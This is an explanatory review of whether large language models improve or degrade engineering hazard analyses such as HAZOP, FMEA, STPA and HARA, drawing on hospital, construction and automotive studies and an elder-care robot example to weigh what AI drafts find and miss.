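# Does AI assistance improve or degrade safety analysis? How AI-written hazard analyses widen or narrow human reasoning

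## What a hazard analysis is and why its quality is hard to measure

A hazard analysis is a structured study of how a system could cause harm. Analysts list the hazards, work out what could cause each one, and choose measures against them, ideally while the design can still change. Safety standards for cars, aircraft and railways call for one. Much of the analysis is text in tables, and engineers have begun to use large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, to draft part of it. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026), a theoretical paper on AI in safety engineering, reports that some vendors promise to cut certification effort by 60 to 80 percent this way.

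Even if an AI draft saves time, it can make a hazard analysis worse. The draft may include hazards that the engineers would have missed, but it may also narrow their thinking, so that they check the listed hazards without considering what is missing. Telling which happens requires a way to measure how good a hazard analysis is and some idea of how good analyses are when people write them without AI, both of which are hard to get.

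Siddique gives the example of a humanoid robot that helps elderly people at home. Suppose it works for a woman with dementia who lives alone, fetching things, reminding her to take her medicine, and giving her an arm to hold when she gets up. A hazard is a state or event of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions of use. The robot's arm going limp is a hazard because the woman falls if she is leaning on it, even though nothing happens if the robot is charging. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, define a hazard by its worst-case conditions, so an analyst has to assume that she is leaning on the arm. They also point out that every method of hazard analysis involves some brainstorming, so the result depends on the analyst's experience, attentiveness, creativity and knowledge of the technology.

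### Five methods

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) cites a count of more than 100 safety analysis techniques used in industry, though analysts apply only a few of them regularly. Five of the techniques appear often in work on LLMs.

**HAZOP**, the hazard and operability study, comes from the chemical industry. A team divides a process into parts and applies a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse", to each part. Pairing a guide word with a quantity gives a deviation, and the team looks for its causes, consequences and existing safeguards. A row in the robot's HAZOP table might read: "Arm speed, more: arm rises faster than the user can stand; cause, wrong estimate of her weight; consequence, she loses her balance." Researchers have used LLMs to fill in the table first, so the team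 starts from a draft.

**FMEA**, failure mode and effects analysis, starts from the components or steps of a system and works upwards to the consequences of their failure. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) sets out the usual sequence for hospitals: choose a process, assemble a team from several professions, draw a flowchart, list what can fail with causes and effects, score each failure, and recommend actions. The team scores each failure, usually out of ten, for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number. An entry for the robot might be "Grip sensor reads too low; hand squeezes the user's wrist; 7 × 3 × 6 = 126." LLMs now draft the rows of such tables in car engineering and other fields.

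**Fault tree analysis** works in the opposite direction. The analyst starts with the accident, lists the events that could cause it, joins them with "and" or "or", and breaks each event down until only basic events remain. The analyst then uses the finished tree to find the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that are enough to cause the accident. One cut set for "user falls while holding the arm" could be "power fails AND holding brake is worn", since either a powered motor or a working brake would have held her. Some LLM tools generate whole trees. Siddique also describes a tool by Shentu and Trapp that suggests further sub-causes while a person builds the tree.

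**STPA**, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every component is working. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) describes four steps. First, the analyst lists the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. Second, the analyst draws the control structure, which shows who or what sends commands and feedback to whom. Third, the analyst checks whether each command could be dangerous if it is absent, wrong, mistimed, out of order, too long or cut short. Fourth, the analyst looks for scenarios in which that would happen. For the robot, a dangerous command might be "Controller commands 'release arm' before the user has her balance", and a scenario might be that the camera mistakes a half-risen posture for standing. Diemert and Weber used ChatGPT for the third step, giving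 it STPA's standard phrases one at a time for a simple water heater. Hong and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o for much more of the analysis, from identifying stakeholders to choosing safeguards, under human supervision.

**HARA**, hazard analysis and risk assessment, is the car industry's procedure under the standard ISO 26262. Analysts combine each malfunction with a driving situation and rate the result for severity of injury, exposure (how much of the time the situation occurs) and controllability (whether the people involved could still avoid the harm). The ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A to D, where D has the strictest requirements. The same reasoning can be applied to the robot: "Arm lets go while lifting the user out of bed; severity S3, exposure E3, controllability C3; ASIL C." An LLM can readily propose malfunctions and situations, but the ratings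 depend on facts about use that may not be in the text it receives, such as how often this user needs lifting.

### Quality as a share of the real hazards

Siddique defines the quality of an analysis as the share of the system's safety-critical issues that it identifies. Write *S* for the complete set of issues and *F* for the ones that the analysis contains:

Q = |F| / |S|

If the robot has 80 hazards and the engineers find 60 of them, Q is 0.75. This definition is simple and matches what most people would mean by a good analysis, but nobody has the complete set of hazards needed to calculate Q. Siddique gives three reasons why nobody can get it.

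One reason quality is hard to measure is that the right answer depends on where the system is used. An unexpected arm movement has low severity in a factory cell with trained supervisors. The same movement has high severity in a rehabilitation clinic, where patients cannot easily step aside, and critical severity in the home of a person with dementia, who may not understand a warning signal. An engineer who copied the factory rating into the analysis of the home robot would produce a row that looks competent but is wrong, and there is no general answer key to check it against.

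The quality of a hazard analysis is also hard to measure because nobody can check its completeness before deployment. A programmer can run tests that pass or fail, but a safety engineer who searches for another week and finds nothing new has only some evidence that the list of hazards is complete. Incidents reveal new kinds of failure, often years after the design decisions, and companies tend to keep their incident records private because of liability and intellectual property concerns.

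Siddique's remaining reason is that competent experts disagree. The paper claims that five experienced engineers will draw five different fault trees for one system, and it treats this as a legitimate difference of perspective. That seems only partly right. If two engineers divide the robot into different subsystems but find the same hazards, their disagreement is harmless. But if only one of them lists "user pulls away from the arm in confusion", and it can really happen, the other has missed a hazard. Experts' analyses differ partly because of style and partly because of error, and it is hard to tell which by comparing the documents.

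Siddique proposes five dimensions of competence in hazard analysis. The robot entries in the table are illustrations.

| Dimension | What it covers | An example for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | Physics of the system, interactions between components, how failures spread | A worn brake matters most during a power cut |
| Standards expertise | Applicable standards, compliance and approval procedures | ISO 13482 covers personal care robots |
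| Operational experience | How systems fail in the field, learned from incidents and debugging | Users hang bags on an arm built for one hand |
| Contextual understanding | How severity changes with place, users and safeguards | A warning tone does not help someone who has forgotten its meaning |
| Judgment | Estimates of severity and likelihood, corrected by past outcomes | Whether a bedside fall is a monthly or a once-in-a-decade prospect |

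This is one author's scheme, and Siddique supports it with typical job profiles rather than measurements of people. For example, a compliance specialist may know ISO 26262 by heart but fail to recognise a new failure mode, and an academic may understand the physics but have seen few machines break. Siddique concedes that the dimensions correlate in practice, and their number could as easily be four or seven. The scheme is useful for its claim that people and AI systems can be strong on some dimensions and weak on others, which a single grade for "expertise" would hide.

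### What studies count instead

Researchers can't determine *S*, so they count something else. People making claims about AI assistance then easily confuse the number of items listed, the number of valid items, and the number of important hazards found.

The number of items is the easiest measure to raise. Hong and colleagues applied their LLM-supported version of STPA to an app that recommends hiking trails, and it produced 1,159 hazards in a few minutes for less than two dollars. The LLM then merged similar entries, with a person controlling how finely they were grouped. This left 50 distinct hazards, though either count accurately describes the same analysis.

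A valid item is a hazard that can occur in this system and cause harm. A hydraulic leak is valid for an excavator but not for a robot with electric motors. Valid hazards also differ in severity. The robot's user might catch a finger in the battery cover, which is minor, or wake at night, fail to recognise the robot and fall while fighting off its arm, which is serious. Siddique's Q excludes invalid items and duplicates but counts these two hazards equally, so an analysis with a Q of 0.9 could still miss the worst hazards, even if *S* were known exactly.

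The length of a list of potential failures is a poor guide to how many of them need action. *A Case Study on Improving Intensive Care Unit (ICU) Services Reliability* covers two hospitals that used a version of FMEA. One team listed 378 potential failures and judged 18 of them unacceptable, while the other listed 184 and judged 42 unacceptable. The hospitals differed, and perhaps their thresholds did too, so we can't tell from these figures which team did better work.

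The risk priority number doesn't settle which failures are important either. Severity scores only rank failures, so an 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, and Shebl and colleagues object that multiplying such ranks has no mathematical meaning. In their example, a failure scored 3 for severity, 8 for probability and 8 for detectability has the same product, 192, as one scored 8, 3 and 8. If the severity of each rises by one point, the products become 256 and 216, so the failure with severity 4 now outranks the failure with severity 9. A study that reported "more high-risk items with AI" based on these products would have the same problem.

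### How well people do without AI

Any claim that AI makes hazard analysis better or worse is a comparison with people working alone. Few studies have measured how well people do alone, and several of the most informative come from hospitals.

*Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (Westgard, 2012), an essay for medical laboratories, summarises a study by Shebl and colleagues of how far two FMEA teams agreed. The teams worked at two large teaching hospitals in the same English trust and separately analysed the same process, the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Each team found about 50 failure modes, but only 17 were common to both. The teams did not agree on the five most serious ones, and one team's risk priority numbers added up to nearly four times the other's. One team made 26 recommendations and the other made 39, and nine of these were the same.

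The overlap can be used to estimate roughly how many failure modes both teams missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. By the same arithmetic, a second team that found 17 of the first team's 50 failure modes found about a third of all the failure modes, which puts the total near 50 × 50 / 17, or 147. The two lists together held about 83. This estimate assumes that the teams worked independently and that all failures are equally easy to spot. Obvious failures tend to appear on both lists, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimate too low. If the researchers counted two wordings of one failure separately, the estimate would be too high. Though rough, the estimate suggests it is plausible that a competent team could list 50 failure modes and miss more than it found.

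Shebl and colleagues then compared the FMEAs with three years of reports from the trust's incident database, 22 of which fell within the FMEAs' scope. The teams had foreseen the type of incident in 13 cases, or 59%. Of the other nine, seven were omitted doses, the most frequently reported failure, and two were prescriptions for the wrong route into the body. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval is wide, at roughly 39% to 77%. The figure also counts incidents rather than hazards, so one overlooked type accounts for most of the shortfall, and reported incidents are only a partial record of what goes wrong on a ward. Still, this is the closest thing here to an outside check, and it showed that two teams of professionals had left out the most common problem in their own records. A HAZOP team would probably have identified omitted doses when applying the guide word "no".

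Abdulkhaleq and Wagner compared fault trees, FMEA and STPA in a laboratory experiment. They trained 21 students, most with little experience of safety analysis, and split them into three groups. Each group used each method once, on a train door controller, an anti-lock brake and an aircraft collision-avoidance system, with two hours for each task. They measured "recall", the number of software safety requirements (rules that software must obey to keep a hazard from arising) found with a method, divided by the total from all methods. Mean recall was 0.231 for fault trees, 0.326 for FMEA and 0.443 for STPA.

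These figures are shares of the requirements the students wrote down, not of the real hazards, so a requirement that every group missed lowers no group's score. The three means add up to exactly 1, which suggests that the researchers summed the three lists without merging duplicates. In that case, three perfect analyses would each have scored a third. The figures for types of requirement, such as missing input or wrong output, are easier to interpret. The STPA groups covered 70% of the types in the pool, the FMEA groups 60% and the fault tree groups 30%. STPA also took longest, averaging 116 minutes against 88 for fault trees. The choice of method therefore changes what novices find, which matters for any experiment in which people with and without AI help also follow different procedures.

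People seem to agree more when they only have to score a list someone else has written, though the findings conflict. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, a study of lung radiotherapy at a British centre, a facilitator sent each team member a list of 34 failure modes. On 17 of them, individual scores for severity, occurrence or detectability varied by more than five points. The team then met, removed two failure modes and added four. *Failure modes and effects analysis for surface‐guided DIBH breast radiotherapy* reports much closer agreement. Two groups with different amounts of training scored the same failures, and only 5% of the risk priority numbers differed statistically. Part of the contrast may be that two groups' overall scores can be similar even when individual members' scores vary widely. The groups' agreement on scores is also little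 evidence of whether they would have thought of the same failures.

Dallat, Salmon and Goode conclude in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System* that their method, Net-HARMS, reaches high validity when several participants' analyses are pooled. This fits the results from the antibiotic teams, whose joint list was two thirds longer than either list alone. The human baseline for an AI therefore depends on whether it is compared with one engineer, one team or two separate teams. Siddique's worked examples assume that an unaided analyst finds 85% of the issues. These studies don't show that 85% is typical, and the antibiotic results suggest it is too high.

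*Investigating situation awareness transition in construction hazard recognition*, by Zhang, Guo and colleagues, cites earlier research in which workers overlooked up to 50% of potential hazards. That figure, which sometimes appears in discussions of hazard analysis, is a poor baseline for design-stage analysis. It is a maximum, and the workers had to notice dangers around them on a building site, whereas design-stage analysts have to imagine the dangers of a machine that does not yet exist.

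Some hazard analyses are never done because staff lack the time. Westgard quotes an editorial by the antibiotic researchers, which estimates that a typical hospital FMEA takes eight people eight meetings of an hour and a half, or 96 hours of professional time. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* reports a trial in paediatric and adolescent hospital care in which staff proposed 19 topics over six months and completed eight analyses. Seven of the others fell through because the participants had no time. For a robot maker with a full safety team, an AI-drafted analysis is fairly compared with that team's own work, but for a ward or a small company without such a team, the alternative may be no analysis at all.

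## What AI systems find and miss when they analyse hazards alone

An AI draft can only cause engineers to overlook a hazard if the draft omits it. LLMs omit some hazards by chance, and the same model may list them on another run. A model omits others on every run because nothing in its training or instructions brings them up. When a model omits a whole class of hazards this way, it has a blind spot that rerunning it won't reveal.

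### Rating a malfunction that someone else has found

In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) present what they call the first industrial benchmark for LLMs on the car industry's HARA. They collected 3,000 cases that certified safety engineers had written in workshops for real car projects, and used 1,000 of them to test nine LLMs, including GPT-5.5. In every case the car produces drive force that nobody asked for, but the situation varies in details such as the road, the weather, the speeds and the other people nearby. The model has to use these details to describe the accident that could follow, name the people in danger, and rate severity, exposure and controllability. A lookup table converts the three ratings into the ASIL.

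Before each case, the researchers showed the model three solved cases. Another LLM scored the model's written descriptions from 1 to 5 against the engineers' own, and the researchers rescaled the scores to 0–1. As a check, certified engineers rated 180 of the outputs, and their ratings correlated closely with the LLM's.

With this set-up, all nine models scored above 0.95 for naming the people at risk. The input already includes the type of road user and the presence of a driver, so a model can score well by repeating them. No model scored above 0.200 for the chain of causes from the malfunction to the accident. If a mark of 1 became 0 and a mark of 5 became 1, a score of 0.200 is an average mark of 1.8 out of 5. Wu and colleagues nevertheless write that the models generally do well at describing hazardous events, which is hard to reconcile with this score.

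One of their examples shows the kind of detail the models leave out. A car is travelling at 40 km/h, 33 metres behind another doing 20 km/h. The engineers wrote that the car unexpectedly produces drive force while going downhill and hits the vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model wrote that the car accelerates on a straight road and rear-ends the vehicle in front. Both describe the same crash, but the model left out the slope and the distance, which affect whether the driver can brake in time. The scenario printed in the paper includes the distance but not the slope, so the engineers may have known about the slope from the project. If so, the score partly depends on information the model never had.

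The models did worst at the ratings. The best result for the ASIL, from GPT-5.5, was a macro-F1 of 0.261. To calculate macro-F1, researchers first score each class separately. For ASIL B, precision is the share of the model's B ratings that are correct, and recall is the share of the true B cases that the model rated B. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of these scores over all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Suppose 70 of 100 cases need no ASIL (labelled QM in the standard, for "quality management") and 10 each are A, B and C. A tool that always answers QM is right 70% of the time. Its F1 is 0.82 for QM and zero for the other three classes, so its macro-F1 is only 0.21. This example is invented, but QM is also the dominant label in SAFARI, so the comparison gives an idea of how low 0.261 is.

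Wu and colleagues also wrote a small set of fixed rules that use no LLM. One rule assigns the highest severity whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved. The rules reached a macro-F1 of 0.171 for the ASIL, higher than 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. On controllability, they beat 13 of the 18.

Telling the models to reason step by step before answering, with the same three solved cases as before, made their ratings more dangerous. Pooled over the nine models, the share of ASIL A, B and C cases wrongly rated QM rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. For ASIL C, the highest level in the data, it rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. A hazard wrongly rated QM stays in the table but no longer triggers the strict requirements that an ASIL brings, so it affects later design work little more than a missing hazard would.

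Accuracy alone would not have shown this. One model, Qwen3.5-122B, went from 23.7% to 53.3% correct ASILs when it reasoned step by step. A likely reason is that QM is common in the test, so a model that drifts towards QM gets more answers right.

Models also overestimate risk. In one case, a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user is crossing 33 metres ahead of a car that is already slowing down. The engineers judged that the driver could usually avoid the collision and arrived at ASIL B. The model rated severity and exposure correctly but gave the worst controllability rating, so it arrived at ASIL D.

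SAFARI covers only one malfunction, and the researchers supplied it, so no model had to discover a hazard. Two engineers reviewed the cases and agreed on about 90% of the annotations, and a senior colleague settled the rest. Despite this high agreement, the scoring treats the engineers' answer as the correct one, so a model would lose marks for describing a different but equally real chain of causes.

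### A worksheet that reads like an expert's

In a HAZOP, the analyst also has to come up with the scenarios. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini the same diagram of a plant's pipes and instruments and had each produce complete worksheets. All four scored above 86% for similarity to an expert-prepared worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid.

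Siddique cites the same range but credits it to Qi, who wrote a different study. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT for STPA on an emergency braking system and a system for managing electricity demand. They concluded that ChatGPT may be inadequate without human intervention because of reliability problems.

Lee and colleagues' two figures are compatible because they measure different things. Similarity scores rise with shared wording and subject matter. Suppose the expert's row reads "Cooling water, less: inlet valve fails closed; reactor overheats", and the LLM's row reads "Cooling water, less: inlet valve fails open; reactor overheats". The rows differ by one word, so they are very similar, but the LLM's row is wrong because a valve that fails open doesn't reduce the flow. HAZOP worksheets also repeat the same guide words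 and equipment names, which raises similarity scores regardless of the scenarios' quality.

In *Trust at Your Own Peril*, Topcu, Husain and colleagues (2025) report the same problem with other engineering documents. When they wrote the prompts carefully, a text-similarity algorithm could not distinguish the LLMs' documents from an expert's. But when they read the documents closely, they found that the models had set requirements too early, given numerical estimates without support, and tended to specify too much. They warn that such faults could be hard to detect, and a reviewer who judges a draft by how professional it sounds is unlikely to catch them.

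Invalid scenarios also take up reviewers' time. Gemini's worksheets had the most scenarios, an average of 34.3 each, valid and invalid combined. If its valid share was within the reported range, about 7 to 13 of those were usable, and the reviewer had to identify and reject the rest. The share of valid scenarios doesn't show how many valid scenarios the models missed.

Lee and colleagues found one clear gap in the safeguards the models proposed, which were mostly procedural, such as having an operator check a gauge. Safety engineers generally prefer a physical device, such as a relief valve, because it works even when the operator forgets.

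### Which hazards go missing

The most direct evidence about which hazards LLMs overlook comes from building sites. In *How Reliable Are Large Language Models?*, Chaudhary, Uddin and colleagues gave five LLMs 16 photographs of construction work, in which a panel of 17 safety experts had identified 120 hazards. With no guidance beyond a request to find all the hazards, each model found only about 30% of them.

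The hazards the five models found most often included falls, excavation, confined spaces and being struck by something, while those they found least often were noise, weather, ergonomics, radiation and pressure. Part of the reason may be that a photograph doesn't show noise or radiation, so a model has to infer them from the tools in use, though the experts had the same photographs. Chaudhary and colleagues add that the pattern matches earlier findings about construction workers, so the models may be weakest where people already need the most help.

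LLMs also seem to have trouble with hazards that arise from a combination of conditions. Iqbal (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, gave five LLMs 60 scenarios with readings from several sensors. When a single reading was over its limit, the models were almost always right. When several readings were elevated together but each was still below its limit, the models gave no precautionary warning. The study is a single-author preprint that tested older models such as GPT-4o, and reading sensors is a different task from analysing a design. Still, an LLM could miss a similar combination in the elder-care robot. A slightly worn brake, a weak battery and a user who leans more heavily than usual might each be acceptable alone, but together they could cause the robot to drop her.

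STPA exists to find such combinations, and LLMs have struggled with it. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA and FRAM, a method that examines how ordinary variations in people's and machines' activities can combine into an accident. ChatGPT's answers were generally more comprehensive, but neither model reasoned about the system as a whole or followed up on its own earlier outputs. Failing to follow up is a serious fault in STPA because each step builds on the one before. If the control structure shows that the woman's daughter can command the robot from her phone, the analyst next has to ask what happens when the daughter sends a command at the wrong moment. If a model omits the daughter from this step, its analysis will leave out the hazards that involve her.

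LLMs are better at brainstorming. For *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, Collier and colleagues (2025) asked product safety professionals to judge ChatGPT's analyses of six consumer products. ChatGPT did comparatively well at suggesting failure modes and ways to reduce risk, but the professionals found its guidance too generic, occasionally outlandish, and shallower than an expert's. Siddique adds that the LLMs in this study struggled with risk assessments that depend on numbers, which fits the poor ratings in SAFARI.

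*From hallucinations to hazards* (Dokas, 2026) also tested LLMs on hazard analysis. Siddique reports that their performance varied significantly between categories of hazard, but credits the work to Bharadwaj in the text and to Dokas in the reference list. If performance did vary this way, an overall score is not much use to a reviewer, because a model with a good average may still be poor in the category that matters most for the system being analysed.

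### Why the same hazards keep going missing

LLMs learn from general text, so they tend to list the hazards that such text discusses most. Siddique expects that an LLM trained on general robotics literature would focus on mechanical failures and collisions and miss how a person with dementia might interact with a robot. Siddique offers this as an illustration and did not test it. The construction results are consistent with it, since falls are a more standard topic of safety training than awkward postures.

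But a model may leave out a hazard that it could identify if prompted. In *Prompt to Protection*, Chaudhary, Uddin and colleagues (2025) used the same 16 photographs but first gave the models a chart of ten sources of energy that can injure people, such as gravity, pressure, radiation and sound, with examples of each. Recall, the share of the experts' hazards that a model found, rose from 0.29–0.38 to 0.62–0.72. The chart names several of the categories that LLMs had done worst on, so it supplied part of the answer, much as HAZOP guide words do for people.

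In a further condition of *Prompt to Protection*, the models also saw three photographs with the hazards marked and were told to work step by step. Recall rose again, to between 0.69 and 0.86, but the marked photographs may account for the gain. SAFARI is a better test of step-by-step reasoning because its models had the same examples with and without the instruction, and there the reasoning made the ratings worse. The difference in tasks may also explain the apparently conflicting results, since going through a scene item by item could plausibly help a model list hazards without helping it rate them.

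The way engineers prompt an LLM strongly affects the hazard analysis it produces. Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* warns that a single request to list hazards often yields inconsistently structured output that is hard to trace. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) try to solve this with software that controls the structure of an STPA. The software creates four slots for every command in the system, one for each way a command can be unsafe under STPA. The LLM must fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply.

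This stops the LLM from skipping a question but doesn't make the analysis complete. Tetteh and colleagues ran five LLMs on an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system. GPT-4o averaged 45 unsafe control actions per system, and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 183. The counts can differ this much because the LLM still draws the control structure that the software uses to create the slots, and it can mark slots as not applicable. If the LLM leaves the daughter's phone out of the robot's control structure, the software creates no slots for her commands. The longer list may also contain more repetition.

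Better prompts also can't supply facts that nobody has written down. An engineer who visits the woman's flat may notice a loose rug beside the bed, where the robot helps her up. The LLM won't have this information unless the engineer mentions it, and by then the engineer has already partly identified the hazard. Siddique argues that gaps in operational experience, contextual understanding and judgment are not mainly a lack of information, so connecting the LLM to a database of documents won't close them. That may be true of judgment, but a good description of the site would presumably help with context.

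Unstated assumptions also cause omissions. An LLM may treat a warning tone as a sufficient safeguard without stating the assumption that the user will hear it, understand it and step back. Diemert and Weber deliberately left some assumptions out of their description of a water heater to test how ChatGPT would respond. One of its answers included the claim that the inflow valve has no effect on the temperature of the water leaving the tank, which ignores the cooling effect of the incoming water.

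The prompt can also rule hazards out. Diemert and Weber told ChatGPT that there were no dangerous events besides the ones they had listed, because without that sentence it had raised others, such as the water in the tank freezing. They had good reason to keep their experiment narrow, but an engineer who copied the sentence into a real analysis would be telling the model to leave out any dangerous event not already listed.

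The study dates from 2023, so its main results are now mostly of historical interest. It found that 64% of ChatGPT's answers contained something correct and useful, and 59% contained something incorrect. Incorrect statements made up about a tenth of the text for the simplest version of the heater and more than a third for the most complex. Siddique cites a later study by Charalampidou and colleagues in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions ChatGPT-4 generated.

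Newer models probably have smaller gaps, though few hazard-analysis tests include them. Tetteh and colleagues had LLMs analyse the hazards of the STPA tool itself, such as a failure to keep a record of what the LLM produced. A program then checked the analyses for eight principles for governing such a tool, and counted a principle as covered if certain words appeared. Claude Opus 4.8 covered all eight, whereas GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini together covered three. This method measures whether a model raised a topic, not how well it handled it.

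### Whether a second LLM would fill the gaps

The hazard studies give little reason to expect that a company could cover one LLM's blind spots well by running a second and merging the lists. When Collier and colleagues tried other LLMs on the product tasks, they found similar strengths and weaknesses. All five of Iqbal's models failed on the combined sensor readings. *GuardianBench* (2026), a test of hidden risks for robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, counts a hazard as missed when a model calls an unsafe case safe, and sorts these misses by the stage at which the model went wrong. In all 16 models it lists, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, the same stage accounted for most of the misses, from 58% to 87%. This is only indirect evidence of shared blind spots, because two models can go wrong at the same stage on different hazards.

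*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured this overlap outside hazard analysis, using multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong and counting how often they chose the same wrong answer. Agreement was substantially higher between more accurate models, and between models that shared a developer or underlying architecture. Better models may therefore miss fewer hazards but have more of their remaining misses in common.

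In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and compares it with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The comparison is loose, because the human figures come from earlier research. Forecasting errors also overlap even without shared training, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens.

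The overlap is sometimes smaller. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) compares five LLMs on 500 calculation tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash's pattern of right and wrong answers correlated only moderately with most of the others', at about 0.38 to 0.54. A company that wants a second LLM should probably choose one from a different developer and check on its own past projects whether the two miss different hazards.

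*Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that LLMs have distinct gaps in knowledge. If some models lacked a particular piece of knowledge and others had it, each model would tend to get the questions that need it all right or all wrong. Ali looked for such groups of questions across 24 models. Apart from differences in overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, which came mainly from one small model. Very little remained after Ali corrected for this preference.

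This result doesn't rule out blind spots that all the models share, because Ali's method relies on differences between models. A question that all 24 get wrong produces no differences to analyse, and the same would be true of a hazard that every LLM misses.

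## Whether people find more hazards with AI help

An LLM that misses some hazards can still help an engineer who misses different ones. Qi and colleagues sort risks by whether the analysts know about them and whether an LLM does. They expect an LLM to help with risks that standards and research papers describe but that a team overlooks in a particular system. For example, a team focused on the design of the elder-care robot's arm might forget that the battery can overheat while charging. An LLM helps less with risks that are new or specific to one system, so the analysts have to find those themselves.

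Experiments suggest that LLM suggestions help people identify hazards they would otherwise have missed. But most participants were students or people working outside their speciality, and none of the hazard studies seems to have checked whether people still found the hazards that the LLM left out.

### Construction students with ChatGPT

The most direct evidence comes from building design. In *Harnessing the power of ChatGPT to promote Construction Hazard Prevention through Design*, Uddin, Albert and Tamanna (2024) randomly assigned 162 civil and construction engineering students to look for hazards with or without ChatGPT. The students had to anticipate at the design stage the dangers that workers would face on site, which designers often know little about. Those with ChatGPT identified about 40% more hazards.

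This is a relative gain, so a student who would have listed 10 hazards alone would list about 14 with ChatGPT. Students were randomly assigned to use ChatGPT, so the group using it is unlikely to have done better just because it contained stronger students. The value of the extra hazards depends on how strictly the researchers excluded items that didn't apply to the design.

An earlier study, *Leveraging ChatGPT to Aid Construction Hazard Recognition and Support Safety Education* (Uddin, Albert, Ovid and colleagues, 2023), reported a larger gain. Its 42 construction students first looked for hazards in photographs on their own and found 34.87% of them on average. After a classroom introduction to ChatGPT, they looked again with its help and found 60.26%. Listing irrelevant items can't explain this gain, because that doesn't raise the share of real hazards found.

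That is 73% more hazards, compared with 40% more in the randomised experiment. But the same students did both rounds, so some of the improvement could come from practice. Some could also come from the suggested prompts, which encouraged students to go through a site by type of work and by piece of equipment, a habit people could adopt without AI. The two studies set different tasks, so we can't use the difference between 73% and 40% to estimate how much practice contributed.

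ChatGPT could not examine the photographs, though one student wished that it could. Students had to recognise the work in a photograph, ask ChatGPT for the typical hazards of that work, such as welding or excavation, and then check the photograph for each one. Another student got no help because they couldn't tell what work was going on. Used this way, ChatGPT works like a checklist for any trade the student asks about. A printed checklist might have produced some of the same gain, but neither experiment compared the two.

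Both experiments used versions of ChatGPT that are now at least two years old. Current models can read drawings and photographs, and would probably suggest more hazards. Nobody appears to have repeated either experiment with a current model or with practising engineers.

Professionals might gain less from AI help than students if they already miss fewer hazards. An analyst who finds 85% of the hazards, the figure in Siddique's worked examples, can find at most 18% more. But by the rough estimate from the hospital study, each antibiotic team found only about a third of the failure modes, about the same share as the students found in their photographs. If that is typical, professionals have plenty of room to improve, though an LLM may not identify the hazards they miss.

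### Experts working with an LLM

Qi and colleagues worked with safety experts and compared three ways of using ChatGPT for STPA. They tried each one on an emergency brake and an electricity system, focusing on finding unsafe control actions, which are commands that would be dangerous in some context. They compared the results with an STPA of each system that other experts had already published.

| Arrangement | What the experts did | Unsafe control actions, compared with the published STPA | Time needed |
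|---|---|---|---|
| One request | Asked ChatGPT for the whole STPA at once | Found some new ones but missed some published ones | Low |
| Step by step | Asked for each step in turn, without questioning the answers | Found all the published ones and some new ones | Medium |
| Step by step with review | Analysed each answer and used it to frame the next question | Found all the published ones and did best overall | High |

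Qi and colleagues claim that ChatGPT may outperform human experts if people design its use carefully, and they base this mainly on the arrangement with review. That arrangement needed only five or six exchanges, about as many as the plain step-by-step version, but the experts used their own knowledge of the system to review each answer before going on. It also took the most skill, so it would not suit a company that wanted AI to replace scarce experts.

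The claim that this outperforms experts is not well supported. The published STPA of the brake has four unsafe control actions for the braking command, such as braking too late to prevent a crash. Qi and colleagues had the published unsafe control actions from the start, and if the experts using ChatGPT had read them too, it is no surprise that they found them all. The study also had no group of experts who spent the same time on the problem without ChatGPT, so the additional unsafe control actions could have come from ChatGPT, from the experts guiding it, or from a second look at a system that someone had already analysed.

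Two expert teams independently checked the results, so the longer lists are less likely to be full of errors. The researchers acknowledge that judgments of correctness depend on the experts' backgrounds. They rated the plain step-by-step version as only partly comprehensive even though it found everything in the published analyses, so they evidently considered those analyses incomplete.

Qi and colleagues also used three kinds of prompt to ask ChatGPT about 38 commands in the electricity system. A prompt that spelled out the elements of an unsafe control action raised the share of correct answers by about 9 percentage points over a plain question. But it produced an average of 1.5 fewer correct unsafe control actions per command than a general-purpose prompt, a difference that was only just statistically significant. A team that wants broad coverage might therefore prefer the general-purpose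 prompt, if its reviewers have time to reject the additional errors.

An LLM can also draft the analysis before any expert sees it. *AI-assisted HAZOP* (Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) describes doing this for a portable water production system, with prompts that divided the task into steps and included worked examples. Experts on the system then reviewed the output for coverage, accuracy and usefulness, which is a better test than a similarity score.

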